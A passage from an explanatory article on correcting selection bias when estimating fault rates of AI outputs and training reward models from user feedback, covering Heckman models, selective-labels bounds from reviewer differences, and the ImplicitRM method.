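| Basis for choosing the pair | k without prompt | k with prompt | Implied fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that prompted ratings are representative | 2.5 | 1 | 18.2% |
| The true values | 5 | 2 | 10% |
| Assume joint normality | 6.5 | 2.6 | 7.9% |
| Another pair that fits | 10 | 4 | 5.3% |

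All four rows fit the counts perfectly. Assuming normality is one way to choose a row, and in this example it leads to a fairly good choice. But the users in the example do not follow a normal model, and there is no way to tell that from the counts.

### What happens without an exclusion restriction

The model can produce an answer even if nothing in the log affects response alone, but the answer then depends entirely on the shape of the data. If quality follows a bell curve and selection removes more of one side than the other, the remaining ratings will be slightly lopsided, and maximum likelihood can estimate ρ from that lopsidedness.

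The clue is weak. In the worked example, the unprompted ratings have a skewness (a measure of lopsidedness that is 0 for a bell curve) of about −0.01. Telling this apart from chance would take more than 200,000 ratings. The model would also wrongly count any natural lopsidedness as selection, as would the tests that assume a bell curve.

Features that affect both quality and response add little information about selection. Suppose the 2% and 20% response rates belonged to code and advice instead of to a coin toss. The operator would again have two averages, −1.21 and −0.70, but advice might be better than code, so the gap would no longer measure selection. With many features, the model can separate differences in quality from selection only through the curvature of λ, which is almost a straight line over most of its range.

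Bailey measures the problem by regressing λ on the features in the quality equation. The R² of this regression is the share of the variation in λ that the features explain. In simulated data where a feature had a modest effect on response, R² was 0.995. An R² that high multiplies the standard error of the coefficient on λ by 14, according to the standard formula for overlapping variables. When the feature's effect was ten times as strong, R² was still 0.616.

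The criminology review shows how often researchers ignored this. Much of the work concerned prison sentences, whose length exists only for offenders whom a judge sent to prison. Of 25 articles in the journal *Criminology* that used Heckman's method, 21 had no exclusion restriction. There were more basic mistakes as well:

- Fewer than a quarter used a probit in the first step, as the formula for λ requires. Most used a logistic regression.
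- Only three clearly calculated λ. Many of the others seem to have inserted the predicted probability of selection instead.
- None discussed correcting the standard errors, which in Bushway and colleagues' own analysis were 10% to 30% too small without the correction.

Some researchers found that the correction hardly changed their results and concluded that selection was not a problem. Bushway and colleagues object that a correction may also change nothing because it failed to capture the selection, especially if the researchers applied it incorrectly. They think it is better to publish the uncorrected estimate and admit the problem than to apply the correction mechanically.

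The few exclusion restrictions in the literature were not always convincing. One study assumed, without arguing for it, that depression and dating affect whether a teenager has a job but have no separate effect on delinquency. Bushway and colleagues insist that only knowledge of the subject, not a technical test, can justify leaving a variable out of the quality equation. A randomised prompt is much easier to defend as an exclusion restriction.

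### Surveys with a randomised question

Bailey built such a randomisation into two online surveys about US politics in 2016, with 1,075 respondents in March and 2,100 in May. A random half of the respondents went straight to the political questions. The others first chose a topic from a list that included politics, sports and movies, and in March 44% of them chose politics. Offering this choice has the opposite effect to a prompt, because it lowers the chance that respondents answer political questions but doesn't change their opinions.

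When the model had only age, gender, education, race and ethnicity, these features explained over 97% of the variation in λ for each of six politicians, and the fitting procedure never reached a solution. Adding the randomised question reduced that share to at most 21%.

Among Republicans in the March survey, the estimated correlation between willingness to answer and warmth towards Hillary Clinton or Barack Obama was about −0.8. Republicans who disliked them were much more willing to discuss politics. Among Democrats, the correlations for Clinton, Obama and Bernie Sanders were between 0.24 and 0.37. The correlations were generally weaker in May, when the one for Clinton was −0.14 among all respondents. An operator should likewise expect ρ to change over time and between groups of users, so an estimate from one month may not be accurate for the next.

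The design also allowed a check that is rarely possible for selection models, because respondents who had chosen sports or movies answered the political questions later in the survey. Republicans who had chosen politics rated Clinton 10.4 points lower and Obama 14.6 points lower than Republicans who had not. These differences match the direction of the estimated correlations. In the March sample as a whole, opposite biases among Republicans and Democrats mostly cancelled out, so checking only the overall average would have missed them.

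An AI product could copy this by offering some users a choice between rating the answer and giving another kind of feedback, then asking everyone for the rating anyway. The comparison would still cover only people who respond at all. Bailey concedes that no technique can establish the views of people who never answer. His own respondents were paid volunteers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

He also ran simulations in which about 1,500 people, 10% of those contacted, took part. When the recorded feature had a modest effect on response, the selection model without a randomised question was less biased than weighting, but its estimates varied so much that its typical error was far larger. With the randomised question, the selection model had the smallest typical error of all the methods, even though it used about 25% fewer answers.

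### Interviewers in HIV surveys

Public health researchers have used the yes-or-no version most extensively. National surveys measure how common HIV is by asking people for a blood sample, and in some surveys up to 30% do not take part. *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates* (McGovern, Bärnighausen and colleagues, 2015) cites studies that followed people over time, which suggest that those who know or suspect they are infected are less likely to give a sample. If so, weighting by recorded features would leave the estimate too low.

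*Correcting HIV prevalence estimates for survey nonparticipation using Heckman-type selection models* (Bärnighausen, Bor and colleagues, 2011) uses the interviewer's identity as the exclusion restriction. Some interviewers persuade more people to participate than others do, but the interviewer's identity should not affect whether a person has HIV. Differences between reviewers of AI outputs can serve the same purpose. The argument is weaker than it would be for a randomly assigned variable. If the most persuasive interviewers worked in the districts with the most infections, a difference between districts would appear as selection unless the model also included the district.

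The correction was large for men in Zambia's 2007 survey. *Validation, Replication, and Sensitivity Testing of Heckman-Type Selection Models* (Clark and Houle, 2014) reproduced it, applied the approach to several other national surveys and one in rural South Africa, and found that the results depended relatively little on the model's specification. This is more reassuring about the calculations than about the assumptions, because all the variants assume that interviewers affect only whether people consent, and the people who refused remain untested.

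Later studies applied the approach more widely. *National HIV prevalence estimates for sub-Saharan Africa* covers 12 surveys from 2001 to 2009 with 138,300 people. *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates* covers seven countries between 2015 and 2018. Of its 142,706 participants, 84.1% gave blood, with rates from 76% in Malawi to 95% in Uganda. The selection models' estimates differed from those of weighting and imputation by up to 5%, with the largest difference in Lesotho.

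Selective response is a much smaller problem for these surveys than for an operator who relies on user ratings. At a response rate of 84%, λ is 0.29, while at 2% it is 2.42. For a numerical score, the same ρ would distort the average about eight times as much at the lower rate, and any mistake in the model would matter correspondingly more.

### Versions for machine learning

Click data from search engines also have a selection problem, because users can click only on results they see. In *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems*, Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues (2020) consider a system that shows the top results and hides everything below a cut-off. Methods that weight clicks by the chance that a user saw the result cannot correct for hidden results, because that chance is zero. They instead adapt Heckman's two steps, first modelling which documents the system shows and then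 predicting clicks with a correction for that selection.

Their method handled noisy clicks better than existing corrections did. Versions that combined it with weights for a result's position on the page were more accurate than the existing methods, provided that position did not affect clicks too strongly. Still, a correction for hidden results has to extrapolate. If the system never shows a certain kind of document, there are no clicks to check the prediction against, so the prediction depends on the form of the model.

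Mai and Wu (2023), in *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model*, try to automate the choice of exclusion restriction. Their method, Heckman-FA, takes a set of features that affect selection and finds which of them should also enter the quality equation. Because 20 features allow over a million possible choices, it samples from them instead of trying them all. It learns a probability of inclusion for each feature by minimising the prediction error on labelled cases, then draws candidate sets and looks for one that fits well and has an estimated ρ in a range the user considers plausible. Mai and Wu report that Heckman-FA beat other regression methods on real datasets.

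This may well improve predictions, but it cannot establish that an exclusion restriction is valid. The method scores each choice by its fit to labelled cases, which selection has already distorted. In the worked example, the two averages would lie exactly on a line whether or not the prompt annoyed people. The user's range for ρ also brings in outside knowledge about the quantity the model is supposed to estimate.

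Recommendation systems complicate the problem because they learn while they operate. Singhvi and Singhvi (2025) study this in *Online Learning with Sample Selection Bias*, using platforms such as the crowdfunding site GoFundMe, where a visitor first decides whether to click on a campaign and then how much to give. The platform never observes what the people who didn't click would have given. The researchers measure performance by regret, the total shortfall compared with always making the best recommendation. They show that the regret of well-regarded algorithms that ignore the selection grows in proportion to the number of recommendations, so these algorithms keep making the same mistakes. Their own algorithm combines Heckman's two steps with a rule that favours options whose value is still uncertain, and its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of recommendations. After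 10,000 recommendations, its average shortfall per recommendation would be about a tenth of what it was after 100.

USC Marshall's *Increasing Charity Donations*, an account from the business school where one of the researchers works, compares donations to user ratings of films, which only people who watched the film can give. It also mentions that income predicts how much people give but not necessarily whether they click. That is a good reason to model the two decisions separately, but income would not serve as an exclusion restriction, which requires a variable that affects whether people click but not how much they give.

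### Adding a known fault rate

Outside knowledge about the population can partly replace an exclusion restriction. In *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) study disease risk when doctors choose whom to test. Their model includes Heckman's as a special case and lets the chance of a test depend on the patient's risk, including risk indicated by signs the doctor saw but did not record. They add two constraints. They fix the overall share of people with the disease at a figure from public health statistics, and they assume that certain features, such as height for cancer, affect testing only through their effect on risk.

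They applied the model to 54,746 younger women in the UK Biobank, a large health database. About 51% had a mammogram within ten years, and 3% of those were diagnosed with breast cancer. The researchers set the overall rate at 2%, which implies about 1% among the untested women. Without this constraint, the model estimated that risk rises with age and then falls, contrary to medical evidence. It had learned this pattern from the few young women who were tested, who were at unusually high risk. Adding the constraint made the trend more plausible.

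Some of the untested women returned for a later visit, which allowed a partial check of the predicted risks. Among them, 4.1% of the highest-risk fifth were diagnosed with cancer during the follow-up period, compared with 1.6% of the lowest-risk fifth. The women who returned may differ from those who did not, so this supports the ranking more than the exact risks. Balachandar and colleagues also note that yes-or-no outcomes make such models harder to fit, and that without constraints the models may not recover the correct parameters.

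A random audit gives an AI operator the same kind of knowledge. If the audit shows that average quality is 0, the operator can find the slope in the worked example from the unprompted ratings alone, since −1.21 / 2.42 is −0.5. The operator then no longer needs the model to estimate overall quality, but could use it to predict the quality of kinds of output too rare for the audit to measure. Those predictions would still assume normal errors and the same ρ for every kind of output.

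None of these studies applies a selection model to feedback on language-model outputs. Mai and Wu list uses in fields including criminology, epidemiology and fairness in machine learning, but not chatbots. The work on search and donations comes closest, because it also studies users' choices on a live platform. But a language model writes a new answer each time instead of ranking existing documents, and the features that an operator records may capture little of what makes one answer worse than another. More of the variation in quality would then be in ε, where the correction depends entirely on ρ and the assumed shape of the errors.

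## Using differences between reviewers

Reviewers of AI outputs differ, like the interviewers in the HIV surveys. Given the same queue, some open many more outputs than others. If the operator assigns outputs to reviewers at random, the queues' mixes of faults differ only by chance, so the outputs one reviewer opens give information about those another leaves closed. Using this information does not require assuming a bell curve, as a selection model does.

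Researchers developed the main methods to study bail decisions. When a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody learns how the defendant would have behaved if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty, which arises when the human decisions under study determine which outcomes anyone observes. Lenders have the same problem because they never find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

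Judges also react to things the data do not record, so the labels are missing not at random. Overlap can fail too. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*).

### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues wanted to compare judges with an algorithm that predicts which defendants will break their bail terms. The obstacle is that the algorithm would release some people whom the judges jailed. Their method, contraction, starts from the decisions of a lenient judge and lets the algorithm make them stricter. Suppose each judge receives 1,000 defendants at random:

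1. Find the judge who released the most defendants, say 900.
2. Rank those 900 by the algorithm's predicted risk.
3. Jail the riskiest 200 on paper, so that 700 remain released, as many as a stricter judge released.
4. Count how many of the 700 broke their terms. The records show this for all of them, because the lenient judge really did release them. Say it was 70, or 7% of the 1,000 defendants.
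5. Compare this with the stricter judge. If 100 of that judge's 700 released defendants broke their terms, the rate is 10%.

Random assignment makes the two groups of defendants comparable, and both policies release the same number of people, so the algorithm did better. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. Chen, Li and Mao (2025) write in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* that this work and a related study of bail showed that algorithms can outperform some judges at reducing reoffending.

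Contraction cannot evaluate a policy that releases more than 90% of defendants, because no judge had a higher release rate than that, and its precision depends on how many cases the most lenient judge handled. *A Causal Approach for Selective Labels* (Mathioudakis) proposes a model that can evaluate policies at any release rate. But the model learns risk from released defendants alone, so it assumes that labels are missing at random, an assumption contraction does not make.

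The 7% may not be the algorithm's rate if it decided alone, because the lenient judge had already jailed 100 people before the algorithm made any choice. Alone, the algorithm might have released 30 of them and 670 of the others. If 65 of those 670 broke their terms, the algorithm's own rate lies between 6.5% and 9.5%, depending on how many of the 30 would have broken theirs. That whole range is still below the stricter judge's 10%, but it could include 10% if the algorithm disagreed with the lenient judge more often.

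### Comparing two reviewers

An AI output gets a label when a reviewer opens it. The same reasoning applies here as with judges, although reviewers mostly open outputs that look bad and judges mostly release defendants who look safe. Suppose an automatic filter flags some of a product's outputs, and two reviewers are each randomly assigned 1,000 of them. Reviewer A opens 100 and finds 60 faults. Reviewer B opens 500 and finds 150.

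To test a tool that scores outputs for risk, the operator can rank B's 500 opened outputs by score and keep the top 100. If 80 of them are faulty, the tool has done better than A, who found 60 faults in 100 reviews. As with bail, this result depends on B's selection as well as the tool's scores, because B had already left half of the queue unopened.

The operator can also compare the two reviewers. Their queues contain about the same number of faults, so B missed about 90 fewer than A, even though nobody knows how many either missed. But B also opened 310 more sound outputs than A (350 versus 40). B's way of working is therefore better if missing a fault is more than 3.4 times (310 / 90) as bad as opening a sound output.

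*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains the general result, which Ben-Michael and colleagues proved for trials that randomly give some human decision-makers an AI's advice. The trial's records are enough to calculate exactly how much the loss from errors differs between the two groups, but not the total loss in either group.

### Bounds on the fault rate

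The two reviewers also limit what the fault rate of the queue can be. A found 60 faults and left 900 outputs closed. If none of those is faulty, the fault rate is 6%, and if all of them are, it is 96%. For B, the same calculation gives 15% and 65%. Because of the random assignment, both ranges apply to the same fault rate, so it must lie in the part they share. B's range lies entirely inside A's, so A adds nothing here. A third reviewer, C, who opens fewer outputs than B but chooses them better, does help:

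| Reviewer | Outputs opened | Faulty | Sound | Lowest possible fault rate | Highest possible fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 40 | 6% | 96% |
| B | 500 | 150 | 350 | 15% | 65% |
| C | 300 | 200 | 100 | 20% | 90% |
| All three | | | | 20% | 65% |

The lower bound is the largest share of a queue that any reviewer found faulty, and the upper bound is 100% minus the largest share that any reviewer found sound. Chen and colleagues prove that this range is tight, meaning every fault rate inside it is compatible with the data. When features are recorded, the operator calculates the bounds separately for each kind of output.

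Ben-Michael and colleagues use the same idea to judge an algorithm that has never made real decisions. As D'Amour explains, they take the good outcomes from one group of decision-makers and the bad outcomes from another, choosing for each the group that reveals more. This gives tighter bounds than contraction, which relies on the single most lenient decision-maker.

The three reviewers opened 900 outputs in total, but the range was still 45 points wide. If A had instead read 100 random outputs, the margin of error would have been at most 10 points either way. Such bounds are mainly useful for old logs from when reviewers chose what to read.

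Sampling error can also make the range too narrow, because the most extreme reviewer sets each end. Suppose 50 equally good reviewers each receive 100 outputs and find 15 faults on average. The luckiest will probably find about 23, so the operator would report a lower bound of 23% instead of 15%. Pooling reviewers with similar habits before calculating the bounds reduces this problem.

If the ranges do not overlap, and chance can't explain the gap, an assumption is wrong. A fourth reviewer who reported 700 faults in 1,000 outputs would contradict B's upper bound of 65%. Either the software did not assign outputs at random or the two reviewers disagree about what counts as a fault.

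### When the data give a single answer

With a further assumption, reviewer differences determine the fault rate exactly. Chen and colleagues treat the assigned reviewer as an instrumental variable, which economists use much as a selection model uses an exclusion restriction. It has to satisfy three conditions: reviewers differ in how often they open similar outputs, the assignment is unrelated to quality, and the reviewer's identity does not affect what the label would be. For two reviewers, their formula is

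fault rate = difference in the share of the queue found faulty / difference in the share of the queue opened.

For A and B this is (15% − 6%) / (50% − 10%), or 22.5%.

The formula's fourth condition is that, among outputs with the same recorded features, the gap between the reviewers' chances of opening an output must be unrelated to the chance of a fault. At a fault rate of 22.5%, A opened 27% of the faulty outputs and 5% of the sound ones, while B opened 67% and 45%, so the gap was 40 points for both kinds. If the true rate were 30%, the gap would be 30 points for faulty outputs and 44 points for sound ones, and the formula would give the wrong answer.

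Chen and colleagues list three situations that satisfy the fourth condition:

- The recorded features contain everything that helps to predict a fault.
- The unrecorded things that make reviewers open an output are unrelated to the unrecorded things that make it faulty.
- Unrecorded signs of trouble raise every reviewer's chance of opening an output by the same number of percentage points.

Under the first two conditions, the labels are missing at random and the operator could have used ordinary weighting. Only the third condition helps with labels that are missing not at random, and it is hard to believe when reviewers have very different habits. If a suspicious citation raises one reviewer's chance of opening an output from 5% to 75%, it can't add 70 percentage points for a colleague who already opens half of all outputs. Chen and colleagues consider the condition often implausible and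 recommend the bounds when it fails.

A weaker assumption gives a narrower range instead of a single number. If A and B agree about which outputs look worst and each starts with those, the 400 outputs that only B opened contain 90 faults, or 22.5%. The 500 that B did not open looked safer, so their fault rate is probably no higher. That puts the overall rate between 15% and 26%.

### Reviewers who differ in skill

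The main objection to all this is that reviewers differ in what they notice as well as in how readily they open answers. Stevenson (2016) found that the bail magistrate who was most lenient on shoplifting was the strictest on robbery, and that the one most lenient on robbery was strict on drug possession. Similarly, a reviewer who knows tax law may open half of the tax answers but hardly any of the code answers.

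Reviewer C's results show how badly this distorts the formula's estimates. Comparing C with A gives a fault rate of 70%, which is above the upper bound, and comparing C with B gives −25%. C opened fewer outputs than B but found more faults, so no single ordering of outputs fits both. An operator with only A and B would have got a believable 22.5% and had no sign that anything was wrong.

One reply is to compare reviewers separately on each topic, so that a reviewer can be strict about tax and relaxed about code. Stevenson used differences within magistrates as well as between them. Separate comparisons deal with specialities that follow recorded features, but not with a reviewer who is simply better at spotting bad answers.

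The bounds still hold when reviewers have that kind of skill, because deriving them requires no assumption about how reviewers choose what to open. A perceptive reviewer even tightens them, as C did by raising the lower bound.

They fail when reviewers differ in how they judge an output after opening it. D'Amour describes a central assumption of the work on bail and loans, that the outcome depends on the decision but not on who or what made it. This is reasonable when a court or a bank records the outcome later, but an oversight label is the reviewer's own verdict. If B wrongly marks a tenth of sound outputs as faulty, the 150 reported faults include about 39 mistakes, and B's range should have been 11% to 61% instead of 15% to 65%. As with audits, the operator can correct this by having a specialist recheck a random sample of each reviewer's verdicts.

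### Classifiers built on a range

An operator can train a classifier even when the fault rate for each kind of output is known only within a range. Chen and colleagues choose the prediction that causes the fewest avoidable errors in the worst case. Suppose the fault rate for one kind of output is between 15% and 65%. Calling these outputs sound would cause at most 30 avoidable errors per 100, if the true rate is 65%, while calling them faulty could cause 70, if the true rate is 15%. The classifier therefore learns to call them sound, and the difference of 40 determines how much weight they get in training.

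They tested this on 10,459 home loans with known repayment outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers, assigned applications to them at random and hid the outcome of every application an officer turned down. The officers' decisions depended partly on a variable that was related to repayment but hidden from the classifiers. Weighting by recorded features did about as well as no correction. The advantage of the new methods grew as the hidden variable became more important. Classifiers trained on the range did better than those trained on the single-answer formula, even when the simulation satisfied the fourth condition. The researchers suspect this is because the formula divides one noisy estimate by another.

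Selective labels also make it harder to tell whether a classifier treats groups of users equally well. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study the trade-off between accuracy for each of two groups and fairness between them. They call the set of best trade-offs the frontier. An algorithm is on it if no alternative is better on one of these three measures and at least as good on the others. They measure fairness by comparing how often each group receives a given decision. This requires no labels, so only the accuracy is uncertain.

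Their method checks whether any possible values of the missing labels would put the current algorithm on the frontier. If none would, they can construct one alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing labels are. So an operator could have good reason to replace a filter that serves English and Spanish speakers unequally, even without knowing its error rate for either group. The approach does not use differences between reviewers. To locate the frontier exactly, the researchers must assume that labels are missing at random and that overlap holds.

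### Filling in labels where experts agree

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova make use of the opposite situation, in which all the experts do the same thing. If no judge would release a certain kind of defendant, there are no outcomes to learn from, and comparing judges does not help. Their 2018 proposal is to treat the experts' agreement as a label:

1. Train a model to predict from the recorded features whether an expert will make the decision that reveals the outcome.
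2. Where that chance is below a cut-off, such as 5%, record the outcome that the experts evidently expected.
3. Train the final model on the real outcomes and the filled-in ones together, with inverse propensity weights for the remaining selection if needed.

They tried this on 83,311 reports to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and the data show whether an investigated child was removed from home within two years. Filling in labels did not change overall accuracy, probably because the model could identify very few reports that call workers would almost certainly dismiss.

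The researchers then altered the data so that call workers dismissed many more reports and were always right to do so. A model trained only on investigated reports now did badly on the dismissed ones, and the filled-in labels corrected this. The result shows that the method works when the experts are right, which the simulation guaranteed.

Most organisations have only one expert look at each case, so agreement between experts can't be observed directly. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues infer it in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) by estimating how much each expert's past decisions contribute to a prediction. A confident prediction based on many experts' decisions suggests agreement, while one based mostly on a single busy expert's decisions may only reflect that person's habits. The method does not need cases to be randomly assigned to experts,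 which matters because call workers on night and weekend shifts may handle different calls from their colleagues. On the hotline data, it significantly improved precision for high-risk cases that call workers recognised but a model trained on removals from home missed.

When experts disagree, any rule for filling in labels requires a choice about whom to believe. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) compares such rules for cases that seven judges decided but the court's Grand Chamber never heard. If four judges found a violation and three did not, averaging the votes gives a label of 0.57. Trusting the judges who found a violation gives 1, and trusting the others gives 0.

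De-Arteaga and colleagues warn in the 2021 paper that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that the observed data alone cannot rule this out. They suggest checking whether the experts' consistent decisions affect demographic groups unevenly, but they do not regard the result as conclusive.

Shared blind spots are a particular danger with AI outputs because a fluent answer can mislead every reviewer in the same way. Suppose 20,000 of a product's 100,000 outputs are well-written summaries with references, and reviewers almost never open them. If 15% cite a source that does not exist, filling in the missing labels as "sound" would turn 3,000 of the product's 10,000 faults into training examples of good work. More reviewers with the same blind spot would miss the same faults, and their agreement would make the wrong labels look more reliable.

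A closed output is also weaker evidence than a dismissed call, because the call worker considered the report and decided against an investigation, whereas the reviewer may have run out of time before reaching the output. An operator should therefore fill in labels only for outputs that the log shows reviewers saw and passed over. Before filling them in, the operator should look up the references in a few hundred of these outputs, chosen at random. In the example, checking 300 would turn up about 45 faults. If the checks turned up none, the rule of three would put the fault rate for these outputs below 1%.

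## Training reward models on user feedback

Public datasets for training reward models hold tens of thousands of judged answers, while the random audits described earlier yield about a thousand a month. Developers would therefore like to train on what users do anyway, such as pressing a thumbs button, copying an answer or sending another message. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CleanRM* that it is hard to get users to compare several answers, but a product can collect signals about single answers during normal use.

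Suppose half of the 100,000 outputs are short answers and half are long ones, written for the same kinds of prompt. Faults occur in 5% of the short answers and 15% of the long ones, so 10,000 outputs are faulty. Users like every sound answer and no faulty one. They copy 20% of the long answers they like but only 5% of the short ones, because a one-line answer is easy to remember. They give a thumbs rating to 1% of sound answers of either length. They also rate 5% of faulty short answers but only 1% of faulty long ones, because mistakes are easier to miss in a long answer.

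| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share that users like | 95% | 85% |
| Share that users copy | 4.75% | 17% |
| Share of thumbs ratings that are positive | 79% | 85% |

The short answers are better, but both signals favour the long ones. A reward model trained on either signal would score long answers higher, and a language model trained on those scores would learn to write them. If it wrote only long answers, the fault rate would rise from 10% to 15%.

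The developer has to decide how to treat answers that received no feedback. If missing feedback counts as dislike, the copy rates, 4.75% and 17%, become the estimates of quality. Dropping the answers without feedback gives estimates of 79% and 85% from the thumbs ratings. Dropping them doesn't work for copies, because only liked answers would remain and a reward model could fit them perfectly by giving every answer the highest score.

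Weighting short and long answers by how often users rate them would not change the 79% and 85%. For copies, weighting would work if the developer knew that users copy 5% of the short answers they like and 20% of the long ones. Dividing the share of answers copied by these rates would give the share that users like, which is 4.75 / 5 = 95% for short answers and 17 / 20 = 85% for long ones. But the developer can't get these rates from the log, because it doesn't record which uncopied answers users liked. The developer can also try to fit a model that estimates liking and copying jointly.

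### Learning from copies and silence

Researchers call this problem positive-unlabelled learning: some examples are known to be positive, and the rest are an unknown mixture of positives and negatives. A standard solution treats the copied answers as a sample of the liked ones. If users copy a share a of the answers they like, each copied answer stands for 1/a liked answers, so

total loss = loss on all answers, counted as disliked + (1/a) × sum over copied answers of (loss if liked − loss if disliked).

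The loss is the error that training is meant to reduce. The first term wrongly counts liked answers as disliked, and the second subtracts their contribution, estimated from the copied answers. With a flexible model, this subtraction can make the estimated total loss negative, so a variant called NNPU keeps the estimated loss on disliked answers from falling below zero.

The formula requires a single value of a that holds for every answer. In the example, users copied 10,875 of the 90,000 answers they liked, so a is 12.1% on average. Dividing the two copy rates by this average implies that users like 39% of short answers and 141% of long ones.

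### How ImplicitRM works

Wang and colleagues designed a method, ImplicitRM, in which the chance of acting can vary with the text. As before, a copy requires both liking and acting. If p(x) is the chance that a user likes answer x, and a(x) is the chance that the user acts,

chance of a copy = p(x) × a(x).

This divides all cases into four groups. The table gives their sizes for a kind of answer that users like 80% of the time and act on 10% of the time.

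| Group | Copy recorded | Share of all answers | Share of uncopied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes it and acts | Yes | 8% | – |
| Likes it but doesn't act | No | 72% | 78.3% |
| Dislikes it but is inclined to act | No | 2% | 2.2% |
| Dislikes it and isn't inclined to act | No | 18% | 19.6% |

A language model whose parameters stay fixed converts each prompt and answer into a list of numbers. Two small networks read this list. One estimates p(x) and later serves as the reward model, while the other estimates a(x). Each round of training has these steps:

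1. Both networks make their estimates for a batch of answers.
2. The method uses the estimates to calculate how likely each uncopied answer is to belong to each of the three possible groups, as in the last column. Copied answers belong to the first group with certainty.
3. It holds these probabilities fixed for the rest of the round.
4. It adjusts the liking network towards the combined probability of the two groups that like the answer. In the example, this target is 100% for a copied answer and 78.3% for an uncopied one. Counting silence as dislike would make the second figure 0%.
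5. It adjusts the acting network in the same way, towards the combined probability of the two groups that act.

This is a form of expectation-maximisation, a common way to fit models with hidden variables.

### Does the objective remove the bias?

Wang and colleagues prove that the objective for the liking network is unbiased, so on average it equals the loss they would calculate if they knew every user's true opinion. The proof assumes that the group probabilities in step 2 are already correct, but those probabilities depend on p(x), which the network is supposed to learn.

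Suppose users copy 8% of a certain kind of answer. If the networks estimate a liking rate of 80% and an acting rate of 10%, the liking network's target is 100% for copied answers and 78.3% for uncopied ones. The average target is 0.08 × 100% + 0.92 × 78.3%, or 80%, so training doesn't change the estimate. If the networks instead estimate a liking rate of 10% and an acting rate of 80%, the target for uncopied answers is 2.2% and the average is 10%, so that estimate doesn't change either. Any two rates whose product is 8% are equally stable, however much data the developer collects. If both networks start at 50%, they settle at about 28% each.

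The two networks have the same structure and input, and the training loop treats them alike, so they would fit the copies equally well if swapped. A selection model without an exclusion restriction can still get a fragile estimate from its assumed bell curve, but flexible networks assume no such shape.

The proof also assumes that liking and acting are unrelated once the text is known. The researchers' simulation breaks this assumption by making users more likely to act on answers they like. This does little harm, because users who dislike an answer never copy it, whether or not they are inclined to act. So a(x) can stand for the chance that a user who likes the answer acts, and the liking network's targets are then still correct as long as p(x) and a(x) are.

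The developer could settle the question by asking a small random sample of users whether they liked this kind of answer. If it asked 400 users and all of them replied, the estimated liking rate would be 80%, give or take 4 points. Combined with the 8% copy rate, that would put the acting rate between 9.5% and 10.5%. The developer would need a separate sample for each kind of answer that might have its own acting rate.

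### What the experiments show

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets in which people or language models had already judged every answer. They used the scores for helpfulness in HelpSteer, overall quality in UltraFeedback and severity of potential harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. They split each set of scores at the median into liked and disliked, then trained on simulated copies of these labels and tested on the true ones. Their main measure was R², the share of the variation in the true labels that a model's scores explain. R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that gives every answer the average score.

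| Method | Treatment of uncopied answers | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | Disliked, with weights | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| NNPU | Mixture of liked and disliked | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| SelectMix | Disliked, but some labels may be wrong | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| ImplicitRM | Three possible groups | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

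ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets, although SelectMix had a smaller average absolute error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. ImplicitRM's advantage over the naive method was largest when users copied few of the answers they liked. On UltraFeedback, the gap in R² was about 0.65 when they copied 10% and 0.10 when they copied 90%. The main tests used a fixed language model that other researchers had already trained as a reward model, which might have made the task easier. However, the improvement was similar with the general-purpose model Qwen3-8B, from 0.48 to 0.75 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

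ImplicitRM can improve greatly on the naive method without finding the true split between liking and acting. Suppose users like half of all answers, the text reveals perfectly which half, and users copy half of the answers they like. The naive method gives each liked answer a score of 50%, for an R² of 0.50. If ImplicitRM's two networks share the copy rate equally, each predicts 71% for the liked answers, since 71% × 71% is about 50%. The R² is then 0.83, even though the true values are 100% for liking and 50% for acting.

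The researchers also tested versions of the method with parts removed. In one version, they assumed that no user likes an answer without copying it. Every uncopied answer then has a target of 0%, as in the naive method, so the two should perform alike. But this version scored 0.68 on PKU-SafeRLHF, while the naive method scored 0.55. Judging by the labels in the results table, the 0.68 may have been swapped with another version's 0.65, which is also well above 0.55. Part of the 0.23 improvement must therefore come from something other than the treatment of silence, perhaps the training settings.

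In the other version, they froze the acting network, and R² fell to 0.65. They conclude that the chance of acting differs between answers. But a frozen network can also get the average chance wrong, which would lower R² even if the true chance were the same for every answer.

In the simulation, every liked answer may well have had the same chance of being copied, as ordinary positive-unlabelled methods assume. This would be true if the formula used the yes-or-no labels. The simulation set the chance of acting at 1 for liked answers and 1/2 for disliked ones, then hid or restored copies at random until a chosen share of the liked answers had one. Disliked answers never produce a copy. With equal chances for all liked answers, even the naive scores would rank answers correctly, given enough data, and would only be too low by a constant factor.

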